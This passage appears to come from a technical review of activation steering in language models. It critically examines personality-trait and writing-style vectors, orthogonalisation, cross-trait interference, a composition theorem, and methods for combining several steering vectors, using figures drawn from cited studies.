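| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism -3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism -2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
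| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism -3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism -3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism -2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness -3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness -3.1 | 0.7; extraversion -1.2 | -0.1; extraversion -1.1 |

Symmetric orthonormalisation reduced the largest cross-trait effect in seven of the ten cases, but the average reduction over all ten was only 0.3 points. The average effect on the target traits hardly changed. Neuroticism barely changes in Ministral under any treatment, which Bhandari and colleagues attribute to that model's training.

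Averages give a similar result to the largest of the four scores, which is a crude measure because it picks out chance extremes and ignores the other three. On Llama, perpendicular vectors moved the target trait by an average of 3.1 points and the other traits by 2.2. The openness vector moved extraversion by 3.0, slightly more than it moved openness.

These scores are based on few answers. For each target trait, they differ by multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth of a point, which matches the eight to ten questions per trait in the BFI-44. The judge therefore probably rated the same eight to ten answers on all five traits.

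### Overlap that orthogonalisation leaves behind

The symmetric method makes the new openness and extraversion vectors perpendicular to each other, but the new openness vector still overlaps with the original extraversion vector. In the example where the original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.68, each new vector has a similarity of 0.37 to the other trait's original vector. If the original extraversion direction is what makes the model sociable, injecting the new openness vector alone still pushes the model towards sociability.

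Removing this overlap from the openness vector would require subtracting everything that lies along any of the other four original vectors. Gram–Schmidt does this fully only for the last trait in the order and partly for the others. In one case on Llama, the Gram–Schmidt vector for conscientiousness moved its target by 3.0 points but openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by at most 0.22. The symmetrically orthonormalised vector had moved those three traits by 1.4 to 2.6 points. This is only weak evidence that linear overlap causes some of the cross-trait effects, because the Gram–Schmidt vector still changed extraversion by 2.3 points and no similar reduction appeared on Ministral.

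The projection in step 4 may also have undone the orthogonalisation. Five vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other in a space of fewer than five dimensions. In the earlier paper, three components captured 96% of the variation between Llama's trait directions. If the later study projected the orthogonalised vectors onto only three or four components before injecting them, some of them overlapped again.

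### The fluency baseline

Bhandari and colleagues report that orthogonalisation made the text less fluent. On a 1-to-5 scale, fluency for openness on Llama fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. Fluency fell most for extraversion, from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. They think orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs to write well.

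The comparison doesn't support this, because the higher figures come from the earlier paper and not from unmodified vectors in the same experiment. The earlier paper had already orthogonalised any pair of vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Selective orthogonalisation in the new study does much the same, yet fluency for openness was still around 4.4 and 2.8. Something else must have changed, and stronger steering is a good candidate because it usually reduces fluency. On Llama, the difference in openness between steering up and steering down was 1.2 points in the earlier paper and about 3.1 points in the new study, even with selective orthogonalisation.

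It is also somewhat unclear what the fluency judge measured, because the fluency prompt printed in the earlier paper contains instructions for rating the personality trait and never mentions fluency. This is probably a copying error, since the trait and fluency scores in that paper differ widely.

### Three trait frameworks and their effective rank

The 2025 NeurIPS study *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found much less overlap between Big Five vectors. It compared three sets of traits on three families of models. The vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs types were nearly orthogonal, with effective ranks of 97 to 99%, while those for an ad hoc collection of traits had an effective rank of 85%. The study concludes that the vectors' independence depends mainly on how the set of traits was designed and much less on the model.

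Effective rank is the number of directions that a set of vectors really uses. Five perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 5, or 100%, and five copies of one vector have an effective rank of 1. There are several formulas for the cases in between. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which analyses reasoning through persona vectors, uses

r = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

where the σ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main directions. For K vectors of length 1 this becomes

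r = K / (1 + (K − 1)·m)

where m is the average squared cosine similarity between different vectors. The Big Five directions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* have m = 0.18, so r is 2.9 out of 5, or 58%.

Another common formula uses the entropy of the singular values, and the same five directions score about 92% on it. The choice of formula matters when comparing studies because, for five vectors, an effective rank of 97% means a typical cosine similarity of about 0.09 by the first formula but about 0.25 by the second.

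The Big Five vectors in the NeurIPS study overlap less than those from BIG5-CHAT by either formula. Both studies used the same five traits, which suggests that the choice of framework alone doesn't determine how much the vectors overlap.

The NeurIPS study also applied Gram–Schmidt, which removed the overlap between vectors but produced "negligible behavioral change". This is to be expected for the Big Five and Myers-Briggs vectors, which were already almost perpendicular and so changed little when made exactly perpendicular. The result is more informative for the ad hoc collection, whose vectors overlapped more.

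Other papers disagree about whether orthogonal vectors allow independent control of several traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends orthogonalising vectors before combining them but says this does not eliminate interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) claims that nearly orthogonal vectors give independent control, although it obtains them by fitting each vector in turn. Researchers have also orthogonalised vectors for writing styles.

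### Why perpendicular vectors can still change several traits

Apart from leftover overlap, nonlinearity in the later layers could also explain why steering one trait changes another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) attributes off-target effects to moving activations in a straight line when the model's representations lie on curved surfaces. Researchers could test whether the later layers are responsible by injecting a weak openness vector and measuring how far activations in those layers move along the extraversion direction. If that movement is absent just after the injection and grows with depth, the later layers are responsible.

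The steered text may also express several traits. In an example from the earlier paper, a model steered against conscientiousness is asked how it would approach an essay for a test. It says it will "just wing it", then that it hates essays, will probably fail and can't think straight. This sounds neurotic as well as careless. If human raters who each score a single trait also find both, then the cross-trait effect comes from the text rather than the judge.

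The judge could still exaggerate the effect on other traits. The earlier paper's rating instructions list positive affect under extraversion and negative affect under neuroticism, so a more cheerful answer raises one score and lowers the other almost by definition. A judge that rates one answer on five traits may also let a good overall impression raise the scores for all the desirable ones. That alone would not explain the scores on Llama, where the perpendicular conscientiousness vector raised agreeableness by 2.6 points but lowered extraversion by 1.1. Giving the judge texts that people wrote to vary one trait at a time would show how much a change in one trait affects its ratings of the others.

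Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how steering one behaviour affects another without using a judge or free text. He extracted vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He then steered one behaviour and measured how the model's probabilities shifted between two fixed answers about another. The cosine similarity between two vectors predicted these cross-effects significantly "but only modestly", so judges alone can't explain the gap between the vectors' geometry and their effects on behaviour.

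Finally, the effects may arise because traits are correlated in people. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* cites a 2010 meta-analysis of such correlations in connection with a "general factor" of personality, which combines high scores on four traits with low neuroticism. Most of the effects on Llama follow this pattern. Human writing probably includes relatively little by people who are, for example, both very open and very anxious, so a model trained on it may be unable to write like such a person. The warmth and sycophancy data in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* similarly contain almost no examples that are warm but not sycophantic. Researchers could test this explanation by extracting the vectors again from dialogues in which the five traits vary independently. If the cross-trait effects shrink, the correlations in the data caused them. If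 the effects persist, the correlations may be built into the model, or one of the other causes above may be responsible.

Strong steering could also hide a benefit from orthogonalisation. Most of the effects are close to 3 points out of 4, so even if orthogonalisation removed a third of the steering effect towards another trait, that trait's score might fall only slightly. Repeating the experiment at half the strength would show whether this is happening.

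### The disagreement with the near-independent result

The two studies of Big Five vectors differ in almost every choice that could matter:

| | Feng and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | The model's answers under contrastive prompts | Dialogues labelled high or low |
| Activation | Average over the response | Last token |
| Layer | Extraction and injection at one layer | Extraction over many layers, injection at two |
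| Vectors injected | One or two | One |
| Score | Steered answers on a scale of 0 to 100, with an unsteered baseline | Steering up minus steering down, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The last row may explain most of the conflict over openness and neuroticism. The unmodified openness vector on Llama gave a difference of -3.5 points in neuroticism. Since no rating can fall below 1, neuroticism must have averaged at least 4.5 when the researchers subtracted openness. The unsteered model scored only 1.6 in the earlier paper, so adding openness could have lowered neuroticism by at most about 0.6. Nearly all of the effect comes from subtracting openness, which also produced the least fluent text. Feng and colleagues only added "inventive" when they combined it with "nervous". Both results could therefore be correct, because adding openness may hardly affect neuroticism, while subtracting it strongly may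 produce distressed and partly broken text.

Differences in how the vectors were extracted probably contribute too. The contrastive prompts target one trait at a time, whereas the high and low dialogues may also differ in mood and politeness. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the persona it has adopted, so a vector from dialogues between characters may not match one from an assistant's answers. But extraction can't be the whole explanation, because some of Feng and colleagues' vectors also overlap.

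*ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes by rotating activations, found that the same pair of vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Bhandari and colleagues made their averaged directions perpendicular, but this doesn't guarantee that the openness vector is perpendicular to the model's extraversion direction at the layer where they injected it. Feng and colleagues extracted and injected their vectors at the same layer, so their cosine similarities at least apply to the layer where the vectors act.

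The models also differ. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that Llama and Mistral models respond more strongly to steering than Qwen models, and Feng and colleagues ran their test of "inventive" and "nervous" on Qwen. Running that test with the BIG5-CHAT vectors on Llama, with both traits steered upwards, would show whether the cross-trait effects interfere when the vectors are added.

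## Opposed traits and vectors that cancel

The tests described so far mostly avoid vectors that clearly oppose each other, such as "calm" and "careless". *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) states a theorem that if two trait vectors have even a slightly negative cosine similarity, no coefficient on the second vector lets the model express both traits.

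This claim is too strong. Opposed vectors do weaken each other, but simple geometry implies a gradual loss, and the theorem's assumptions don't justify a sudden loss.

### The composition theorem

The paper's main subject is a way to measure personality from activations, and the theorem is part of its theoretical background. It concerns an activation h to which two trait vectors are added:

h(λ) = h + v_A + λ·v_B

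The first vector always has a coefficient of 1, and only λ varies. The theorem uses α for the cosine similarity of the two vectors (called c in the geometry above). Each trait's loss is 1 minus its average judge score on a scale from 0 to 1, so a loss near zero means the model expresses the trait almost fully.

In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. A small push changes a trait's underlying score in proportion to the push's component along that trait's direction. The error grows at most with the square of the push, and a higher underlying score never increases the loss.
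2. Training a model to have a trait shifts its activations almost entirely along that trait's direction. A small number β limits the rest of the shift.
3. Each vector, added alone at a coefficient of 1, brings its trait close to the maximum score.

If α is zero or positive, both losses are small whenever

λ ≥ 1 − α + Cβ

where C is an unspecified constant. The possible loss on trait A grows with λβ, so λ can't increase without limit. If α is negative, then for every λ at least one of the two losses stays above some fixed amount.

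If α = 0.3 and the vectors have length 1, the condition becomes λ ≥ 0.7 plus the noise term. The first vector already contributes 0.3 along trait B's direction, so adding 0.7 of the second vector brings the total to 1, the same as B's own vector contributes alone at full strength. The total along trait A's direction is 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.21, which is more than required.

The formula assumes the vectors are the same length. If v_A were half as long as v_B, it would supply only 0.15 of the push required for B, and λ would have to be at least 0.85.

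### Why the theorem excludes moderately opposed pairs

The January 2026 version of the paper contains no proof, but the same condition on λ appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Ma and colleagues cite. The cited paper is about the other kind of task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights.

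Li and colleagues prove their result for a one-layer, single-head transformer that sorts inputs into two classes. Some tokens in each input point along the task's characteristic pattern, others point the opposite way, and the majority decides the class. Fine-tuning concentrates attention on these tokens and turns many rows of the feed-forward weights towards the pattern or its opposite. A merged model succeeds if its summed weights keep both effects for both tasks. Each task's weight change helps with the other task when their patterns are aligned, but when the patterns are opposed, the model does better on the first task with a negative λ and on the second with a positive one.

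That alone doesn't make success impossible, because a compromise might be good enough for both tasks. The compromise fails because of the hinge loss, which is

loss = max(1 − m, 0)

where m is the margin, a measure of how strongly the model favours the correct class. The loss reaches zero only when the margin is at least 1.

A simplified linear version shows the effect. For α = −0.3, the two margins are 1 − 0.3λ and λ − 0.3. The first is at least 1 only if λ ≤ 0, and the second only if λ ≥ 1.3, so no λ satisfies both conditions. At λ = 1, however, both margins are 0.7, so the model still chooses the correct class for both tasks. This is a failure under the theorem only because the theorem requires margins of at least 1.

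Personality traits have no obvious equivalent of this cut-off, and the assumptions in Ma and colleagues don't include one. Suppose each trait reaches its maximum score at half the usual push. With α = −0.3 and λ = 1, each trait gets a push of 0.7, so the model expresses both fully. This example satisfies all three assumptions, so the negative half of the theorem doesn't follow from them.

The theorem's result also depends on fixing the first coefficient at 1. If both coefficients can change, setting each to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, restores the full component along both directions but makes the total push stronger. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about this stronger push, which becomes severe only as the vectors approach exact opposition.

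The assumptions are also doubtful for real models. When Feng and colleagues tested single vectors with a coefficient of 1, "nervous" and "self-interested" scored far below the near-maximum that the third assumption requires. The second assumption describes a retrained model, in which the shift is proportional to how far the activation already points along the trait's direction. Adding a persona vector instead shifts every activation by the same amount. If an activation points away from the trait, retraining would shift it further away, while the persona vector would shift it back toward the trait. The first assumption is reasonable for small shifts, but steering often uses large ones.

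Li and colleagues tested their theorem on an image classifier that had to tell odd digits from even ones. In two of the datasets, colour predicted the answer in opposite ways, with odd digits mostly red in one and mostly green in the other. At the best λ, the merged model was 79.5% accurate on the first dataset and 62.5% on the second, while separately fine-tuned models reached about 96% on each. Merging worked much better for unrelated tasks, with accuracies of 91.8% and 88.4%.

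So strong opposition does damage. But the opposed pair with a reported correlation was at -0.85, which provides no evidence about a pair at -0.3.

The accuracies also suggest that merging partly cancelled the two colour rules but kept the knowledge that both tasks shared. A classifier that used only colour would have accuracies adding up to about 100%, since any colour rule that helped on one dataset would hurt equally on the other. The merged model's accuracies add up to 142%, so it must also have used the shapes of the digits.

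### Suppressing one trait while keeping another

The companion theorem in Ma and colleagues is about expressing trait A while removing trait B. It has three cases:

- If the vectors are perpendicular, any sufficiently negative λ suppresses B and preserves A.
- If they are opposed, any λ between −c/α² and c/|α| does so, where c is a fixed positive constant.
- If they are mildly aligned, a small λ of zero or above keeps B below full strength without harming A.

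The upper limit in the second case can't be right. It grows without bound as α approaches zero, so for some slightly opposed pairs of traits, adding twice the vector for trait B would remove trait B. The corresponding theorem by Li and colleagues allows only negative values of λ for opposed tasks.

A trait is easiest to remove when it opposes the one to be kept. Suppose we subtract v_B from v_A to keep trait A and remove trait B, where both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is α. If α = −0.5, the component along A rises from 1 to 1.5 and the component along B falls from −0.5 to −1.5, so the subtraction helps with both aims. If α = 0.5, the component along B falls only to −0.5, and the component along A is halved to 0.5.

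Ma and colleagues write that this happens "empirically", but they report no experiment on either theorem. Their experiments test whether their personality measure stays stable when prompt wording changes.

The digit classifier provides some evidence for the idea. With unrelated tasks, subtraction reduced accuracy on the second task to 50.3%, which is chance, and left the first at 95.0%. With aligned tasks, no λ removed the second task without harming the first. With opposed tasks, accuracy on the second fell to 5.0%, far below chance, so the model was giving the wrong answer almost every time rather than guessing. The first task's colour rule would produce nearly the same result without any subtraction. Subtracting an opposed trait may likewise produce its reverse rather than a neutral manner.

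Subtraction can also remove more than the trait. *Personality Vector* (2025), which works with differences in weights, found that subtracting a vector for a high level of a trait lowered the trait's questionnaire score, as intended, but also led the model to add disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The paper attributes the disclaimers to the loss of conversational and emotional features that all its personality vectors share. Some of the drop in the score may therefore come from the model no longer answering as a person would.

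### "Outgoing" minus "solitary"

Feng and colleagues subtracted activation vectors from one another and measured the effects with their adapted Big Five questionnaire. "Outgoing" minus "solitary" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" did alone. "Outgoing" minus "compassionate" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

The first result follows from geometry, because the vectors for opposite poles point in roughly opposite directions. Subtracting "solitary" is therefore much like adding more "outgoing". If their cosine similarity were -0.8, the combined vector would have a component of 1.8 along "outgoing". Doubling the coefficient of "outgoing" also raises its score. To show that subtraction does anything more, the experiment would need to compare the combined vector with "outgoing" alone at a coefficient of about 1.8.

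The second result shows that a researcher can raise one trait while lowering another. It fits the theorem on negation, but it doesn't test cancellation because the two vectors were not meant to undo each other.

Adding "outgoing" and "solitary" would be a direct test, but Feng and colleagues do not describe that combination. If two vectors have equal length, their sum is perpendicular to their difference, so the contrast between outgoing and solitary would vanish at the injection site, leaving only what the two vectors have in common. If both were extracted from answers with a strong personality, the remainder might make the model more expressive without making it more or less sociable.

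### Elena's refusal

Feng and colleagues also present a case study of conflicting traits in PERSONA-FLOW, their system for conversations. Elena, a public defender, receives an invitation to a team lunch while she has urgent court deadlines. In their view, she needs high conscientiousness to put work first and low agreeableness to refuse firmly, while the model is agreeable by default. They steer it with

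v = 1.0 · dependable − 1.0 · outgoing − 0.5 · compassionate

Both models decline the invitation, but the steered model does so more firmly. The unsteered model thanks the colleague warmly and writes that it is "just swamped with case prep right now". The steered model replies "Thanks, but I'll pass this time" and mentions urgent files for the next day's hearings.

Here the situation conflicts with the model's default manner. The three parts of the steering vector need not conflict with one another, and two of them may reinforce each other. "Outgoing" overlaps with "careless", the opposite of "dependable", so subtracting "outgoing" probably pushes the model towards dependability.

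Feng and colleagues describe the combination as a prioritised balance "rather than a simple sum", but the formula is a weighted sum whose coefficients set the priorities before the vectors are added. The example includes no trait scores and no replies steered with each vector separately, so subtracting "compassionate" alone might have produced the same refusal.

### Three ways to get the same score

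Suppose that someone does add "outgoing" and "solitary", and the extraversion score stays near its unsteered value of 45. The obvious conclusion is that the vectors cancelled. But a flat average could arise in three ways:

- **Cancellation.** The pushes remove each other, and every reply is about as sociable as an unsteered one.
- **Alternation.** A reply accepts a party invitation eagerly, then asks to be left alone. The two halves average out.
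- **One trait winning.** Some replies are strongly outgoing and others strongly solitary, so the average over all replies is moderate.

Even for a single reply, the judge's score may not distinguish neutrality from contradiction or incoherence. On the five-point scale that Feng and colleagues use for their questionnaire, a 3 means a "moderate/neutral level", with "mixed or unclear evidence" in brackets, so all three kinds of reply could receive it.

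If the same trait dominates every time, the extraversion score will shift to show it. But averaging two separate trait scores can still hide it, since scores of 90 and 10 have the same average as two scores of 50.

Zeng and colleagues studied 171 trait pairs and scored the two traits in each pair separately. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points compared with steering for that trait alone. A pair was dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20. There were 64 constructive pairs, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. All the destructive pairs were among the 120 in which both traits were steerable, so a third of those pairs were destructive.

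One trait therefore often dominates at the strength they used. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also found that one trait often dominated when two vectors were applied together. Trait expression fell by at least 15% with every method tested, and many outputs scored below 75% for coherence.

The 40 "destructive" pairs are harder to interpret. Their vectors may have cancelled, but the same label would also fit replies that alternated between the traits or text that broke down under such strong steering. The definitions also overlap, since a pair in which both traits lose 30 points but one still scores 60 fits both "dominant" and "destructive".

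Researchers could tell these outcomes apart by scoring each sentence as well as each reply. If the vectors cancel, sentence scores would cluster around the unsteered level. If a reply alternates between the traits, its sentence scores would vary widely. If one trait dominates, sentence scores would be similar within a reply but might differ between replies. A coherence score would identify broken text. Researchers could also check the results without the judge by projecting each token's activations in a later layer onto the trait's direction.

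## Thirty-six writing styles, combined up to four at a time

People who write with a language model may want several styles at once, such as a step-by-step summary that uses similes and reads like a children's book. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Melanie Subbiah, Zara Hall and Kathleen McKeown tested whether vectors can produce such combinations. They extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and applied up to four together. With every method they tried, the styles came through less clearly than with single vectors, and the loss grew as they combined more vectors.

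This is good evidence that the common ways of combining style vectors work poorly, but much weaker evidence that the vectors interfere with one another, because some of the methods steered the model more strongly than any single vector had, and the others weakened each vector as more were added.

### What a single style vector can do

The vectors come from the persona vector recipe, with an instruction such as "use similes in the response" in place of a character trait. Subbiah and colleagues then tuned the layer and coefficient for each style:

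1. They tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, with five questions for each setting.
2. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest style score.
3. They searched again in steps of 0.1, up to 0.5 on either side of that coefficient.

GPT-4.1-mini gave both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. In a coherence prompt that Sun and Zhang print, 50 means an answer makes some sense but rambles, and 100 means it shows no sign of confusion. Researchers often accept anything above 50, so 75 is a strict threshold.

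Six styles were among the ten most effective on both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. Six others were among the ten least effective on both: tweets, screenplays, rhymes, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure and conditional expressions. Emojis worked well only on Qwen, and onomatopoeia only on Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote fluent text without the style.

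Subbiah and colleagues think a style is easy to steer if models already tend to write that way and if it affects the whole text, unlike rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines. The second condition doesn't fit their results well. Steering worked for rhetorical questions and capitalised words, which appear only here and there, but not for a screenplay format, which affects every line.

The part about existing habits is more plausible, but it may only reflect how the styles were ranked. The ranking uses the score after steering, not the gain over the unsteered model. Chat models often write formal, step-by-step answers anyway, so these styles could rank high even if their vectors have little effect. "Compassionate" had the same problem in the Big Five experiments.

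Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the same recipe to 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and also found that results varied widely across formatting styles. Double spacing worked, but capital letters often scored below the baseline. The distance between a behaviour's positive and negative activations did not correlate with how well its vector worked (r = -0.045). A vector's length is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its style needs to be applied, which is a problem for any method that gives all vectors the same length.

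### From short answers to emails and summaries

The style vectors come from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. To test the vectors on other tasks, Subbiah and colleagues used PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes emails and summaries for users with fixed style preferences. They sampled 25 texts from each of nine sources, which gave 125 summaries and 100 emails.

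Many effects did not carry over from the short questions to PLUME. Second-person narration and headers became much weaker on both models, and more styles weakened in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so a strong style is less natural there. However, the tweet style, which was among the worst on the short questions, became much stronger on PLUME, perhaps because a short summary of a forum post already resembles a tweet. Scores for unsteered summaries would show how much the vector contributed to that result.

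The judge also changed with the task. GPT-4o rated each style from -2 to 2 on PLUME, while GPT-4.1-mini rated the short answers from 0 to 100. Some of the apparent change may come from one judge being stricter than the other.

### Four ways to combine the vectors

In the table below, v1 and v2 are the vectors for two styles, a1 and a2 are their tuned coefficients, and u1 and u2 are v1 and v2 rescaled to length 1.

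| Method | What the method adds | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | a1·v1 + a2·(v2 − (v2·u1)·u1) | The tuned layer that both vectors share |
| Different layers | a1·v1 and a2·v2, separately | Each vector's own tuned layer |
| Tuned mean | (a1·v1 + a2·v2) / 2 | The tuned layer that both vectors share |
| Mean of unit vectors | α·(u1 + u2) / 2 | Layer 16 for all pairs, or layer 20 for all pairs |

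These methods are more alike than they look from their formulas. The orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean apply only when both vectors have the same tuned layer. Otherwise, both reduce to "different layers". When the tuned layers are the same, "different layers" moves the second vector down by one layer, which is close to a plain sum because the residual stream carries an injection from one layer to the next.

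The orthogonalised sum is a two-vector version of Gram–Schmidt, so it preserves the push towards the first style and weakens the push towards the second. *ORBIT* gives cosine similarities for comparable pairs of tones, including -0.45 for "concise" and "expert". If both pushes have length 1, a plain sum of these two has a component of 0.55 along each. Orthogonalising restores the first component to 1 but lowers the second to about 0.35. For "casual" and "empathetic", whose similarity is 0.46, a plain sum gives 1.46 along each, and the orthogonalised sum gives 1 and 1.25. The method therefore reduces oversteering in aligned pairs but further weakens the second style in opposed pairs.

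Averaging unit vectors discards the tuned coefficients and uses the same α for every style. Subbiah and colleagues set α to about twice the average length of the style vectors at each layer, which gave 30 and 58 at layers 16 and 20 of Qwen, and 4 and 8 on Llama. The larger values on Qwen don't mean stronger steering, because the length of the residual stream varies considerably between model families, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average length of about 1,577 at one layer of a small Qwen3 model and about 35 at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

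### Two styles at once

Subbiah and colleagues compared the methods on the short questions so that a change of task would not affect the results. Style expression is the average over both styles, and "change" is the difference from the single-vector score.

| Model and method | Style expression | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, orthogonalised sum | 46.8 | -28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, different layers | 49.9 | -26.6 | 40.5 |
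| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 | -29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | -40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | -20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, orthogonalised sum | 56.5 | -15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, different layers | 53.0 | -18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 | -19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit vectors, layer 16 | 46.2 | -25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit vectors, layer 20 | 49.2 | -22.7 | 87.6 |

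Even the smallest loss, 15.7 points for the orthogonalised sum on Llama, is more than a fifth of the single-vector score. The standard errors on style expression are 3 to 5 points, so chance could explain many of the differences between methods. Most of the differences in coherence are much larger than their standard errors.

The rows may not all cover the same pairs, since the single-vector average behind them (the combined score minus the change) differs. On Qwen it is 75.3 for the orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean but about 76.5 for the other three methods, and on Llama the figures are 72.2 and 71.9. The first two methods may have scores only for pairs with a shared tuned layer, which would make them directly comparable with each other but only roughly comparable with the rest. If their averages instead include pairs for which they reduced to "different layers", the real differences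 among the orthogonalised sum, the tuned mean and "different layers" are larger than the table shows.

On Qwen, unit vectors at layer 20 did best on style and produced far more coherent text than any of the three methods with tuned coefficients. On Llama, switching from the orthogonalised sum to unit vectors at layer 20 raised coherence by 32 points but lowered style by 7.

Experiments with single vectors show how both patterns can arise. In Bas and Novak's tests, coherence fell as the coefficient increased, while trait expression rose to a peak and then fell. The two therefore moved in opposite directions below the peak and fell together above it. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy registers, found that coherence declined at the middle-layer strengths that controlled the register best, which matches the pattern below the peak.

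The orthogonalised sum and "different layers" probably took many pairs past the peak. Tuning had already set each coefficient to give the strongest style that kept coherence at 75 or above. Adding a second vector at its full coefficient makes the combined vector about 41% longer if the two are perpendicular and equally long. Each vector was already near the coherence limit by itself, so there was little room for this increase, and average coherence fell to between 37 and 56 with these methods.

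Subbiah and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that vectors at different layers amplify each other, while at a shared layer the model can balance their competing effects. But on Qwen, the orthogonalised sum was no more coherent than "different layers", even though it puts both vectors at one layer when it can. Steering strength explains the results better. The tuned mean steers roughly half as strongly as the orthogonalised sum, which raised coherence by 11 points on Qwen and 9 on Llama, and lowered style expression by only 1.4 and 4.2.

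The paper also reports that one style often dominated, especially with unit vectors. At layer 20 on Qwen, the first style in each pair averaged 63.0 and the second 49.7. But the mean of unit vectors doesn't depend on the order of the styles, so a gap between these averages can come only from chance or from easier styles being listed first more often. The tuned mean doesn't depend on order either, and it had a larger gap on Llama, with 61.9 for the first style and 42.8 for the second. Measuring dominance would require averaging the absolute difference between the two styles' scores in each pair.

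### Weaker vectors without interference

Unit vectors kept the text coherent but still lost 20 to 40 points of style expression. Averaging alone could be responsible. For n perpendicular unit vectors, the mean multiplied by α has these properties:

component along each vector = α / n

total length = α / √n

The second formula follows from the first. The n components are perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is n·(α/n)², or α²/n. Real vectors can be nearly perpendicular too. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three such unit vectors in a Gemma model, the sum had a length of 1.724, compared with √3 (about 1.732) for exactly perpendicular ones.

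For Qwen at layer 20, where α was 58, the formulas give:

| Vectors combined | Push along each style | Total length | Coefficient on an average style vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 2 |
| 2 | 29 | 41 | 1 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 33.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 29 | 0.5 |

The last column uses the average vector length of about 29 that the choice of α implies. As the number of vectors grows, each style gets a weaker push, which could reduce its expression. The total push also shrinks, which could make the text more coherent. Both effects would occur even if the vectors didn't influence each other.

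This dilution is harder to see because the single-vector scores come from tuned coefficients, which started at 1 and could exceed 5. Suppose a style with a vector of average length needed a coefficient of 3. Its strength would be 87 alone but 29 in the mean of two unit vectors, a third as much, so the single and combined scores don't test the style at equal strength.

Weakening a vector this much can remove most of its effect, as it did with "nervous" in the Big Five experiments. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found similar drops when they steered summaries of news articles with single vectors. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a sentiment vector raised the average score from -0.08 to 0.79 at a coefficient of 2 but only to 0.20 at 1. A topic vector raised the score from 0.14 to 0.25 at 2 but only to 0.16 at 1, so halving the coefficient removed about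 four fifths of its effect.

Averaging can also do more than dilute. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, extracted a separate vector for each aspect of one author's style, such as tone, perspective and figurative language. These vectors had a large part in common, plus remainders that conflicted with one another. If each vector is the common part b plus its own remainder r, then

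mean = b + (r1 + r2 + … + rn) / n

Averaging n vectors keeps the part they share at full strength. It shrinks the rest of each vector to 1/n of its size, and any of these remainders that point in opposite directions also cancel. Tran and colleagues therefore give more weight to components that are large and agree across aspects.

The 36 style vectors could behave the same way. Styles such as archaic language, slang and old-time radio all depart from an assistant's ordinary voice, so their vectors may share a direction towards unusual writing. Steering with their average would then produce writing that is lively in general but shows little of any particular style. The style vectors probably overlap less than the aspect vectors in Tran and colleagues' work, because those all come from the same text for a given author.

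### Three and four styles

Subbiah and colleagues tested larger combinations on PLUME, where each source comes with a set of preferences they describe as complementary. Style expression fell with every method as they added vectors, and most methods scored zero or below with four. The methods with tuned coefficients began to produce incoherent text, but text from unit vectors stayed coherent and became more so as they added more. Unit vectors at layer 20 gave the best balance on Qwen, while the tuned mean did best on Llama.

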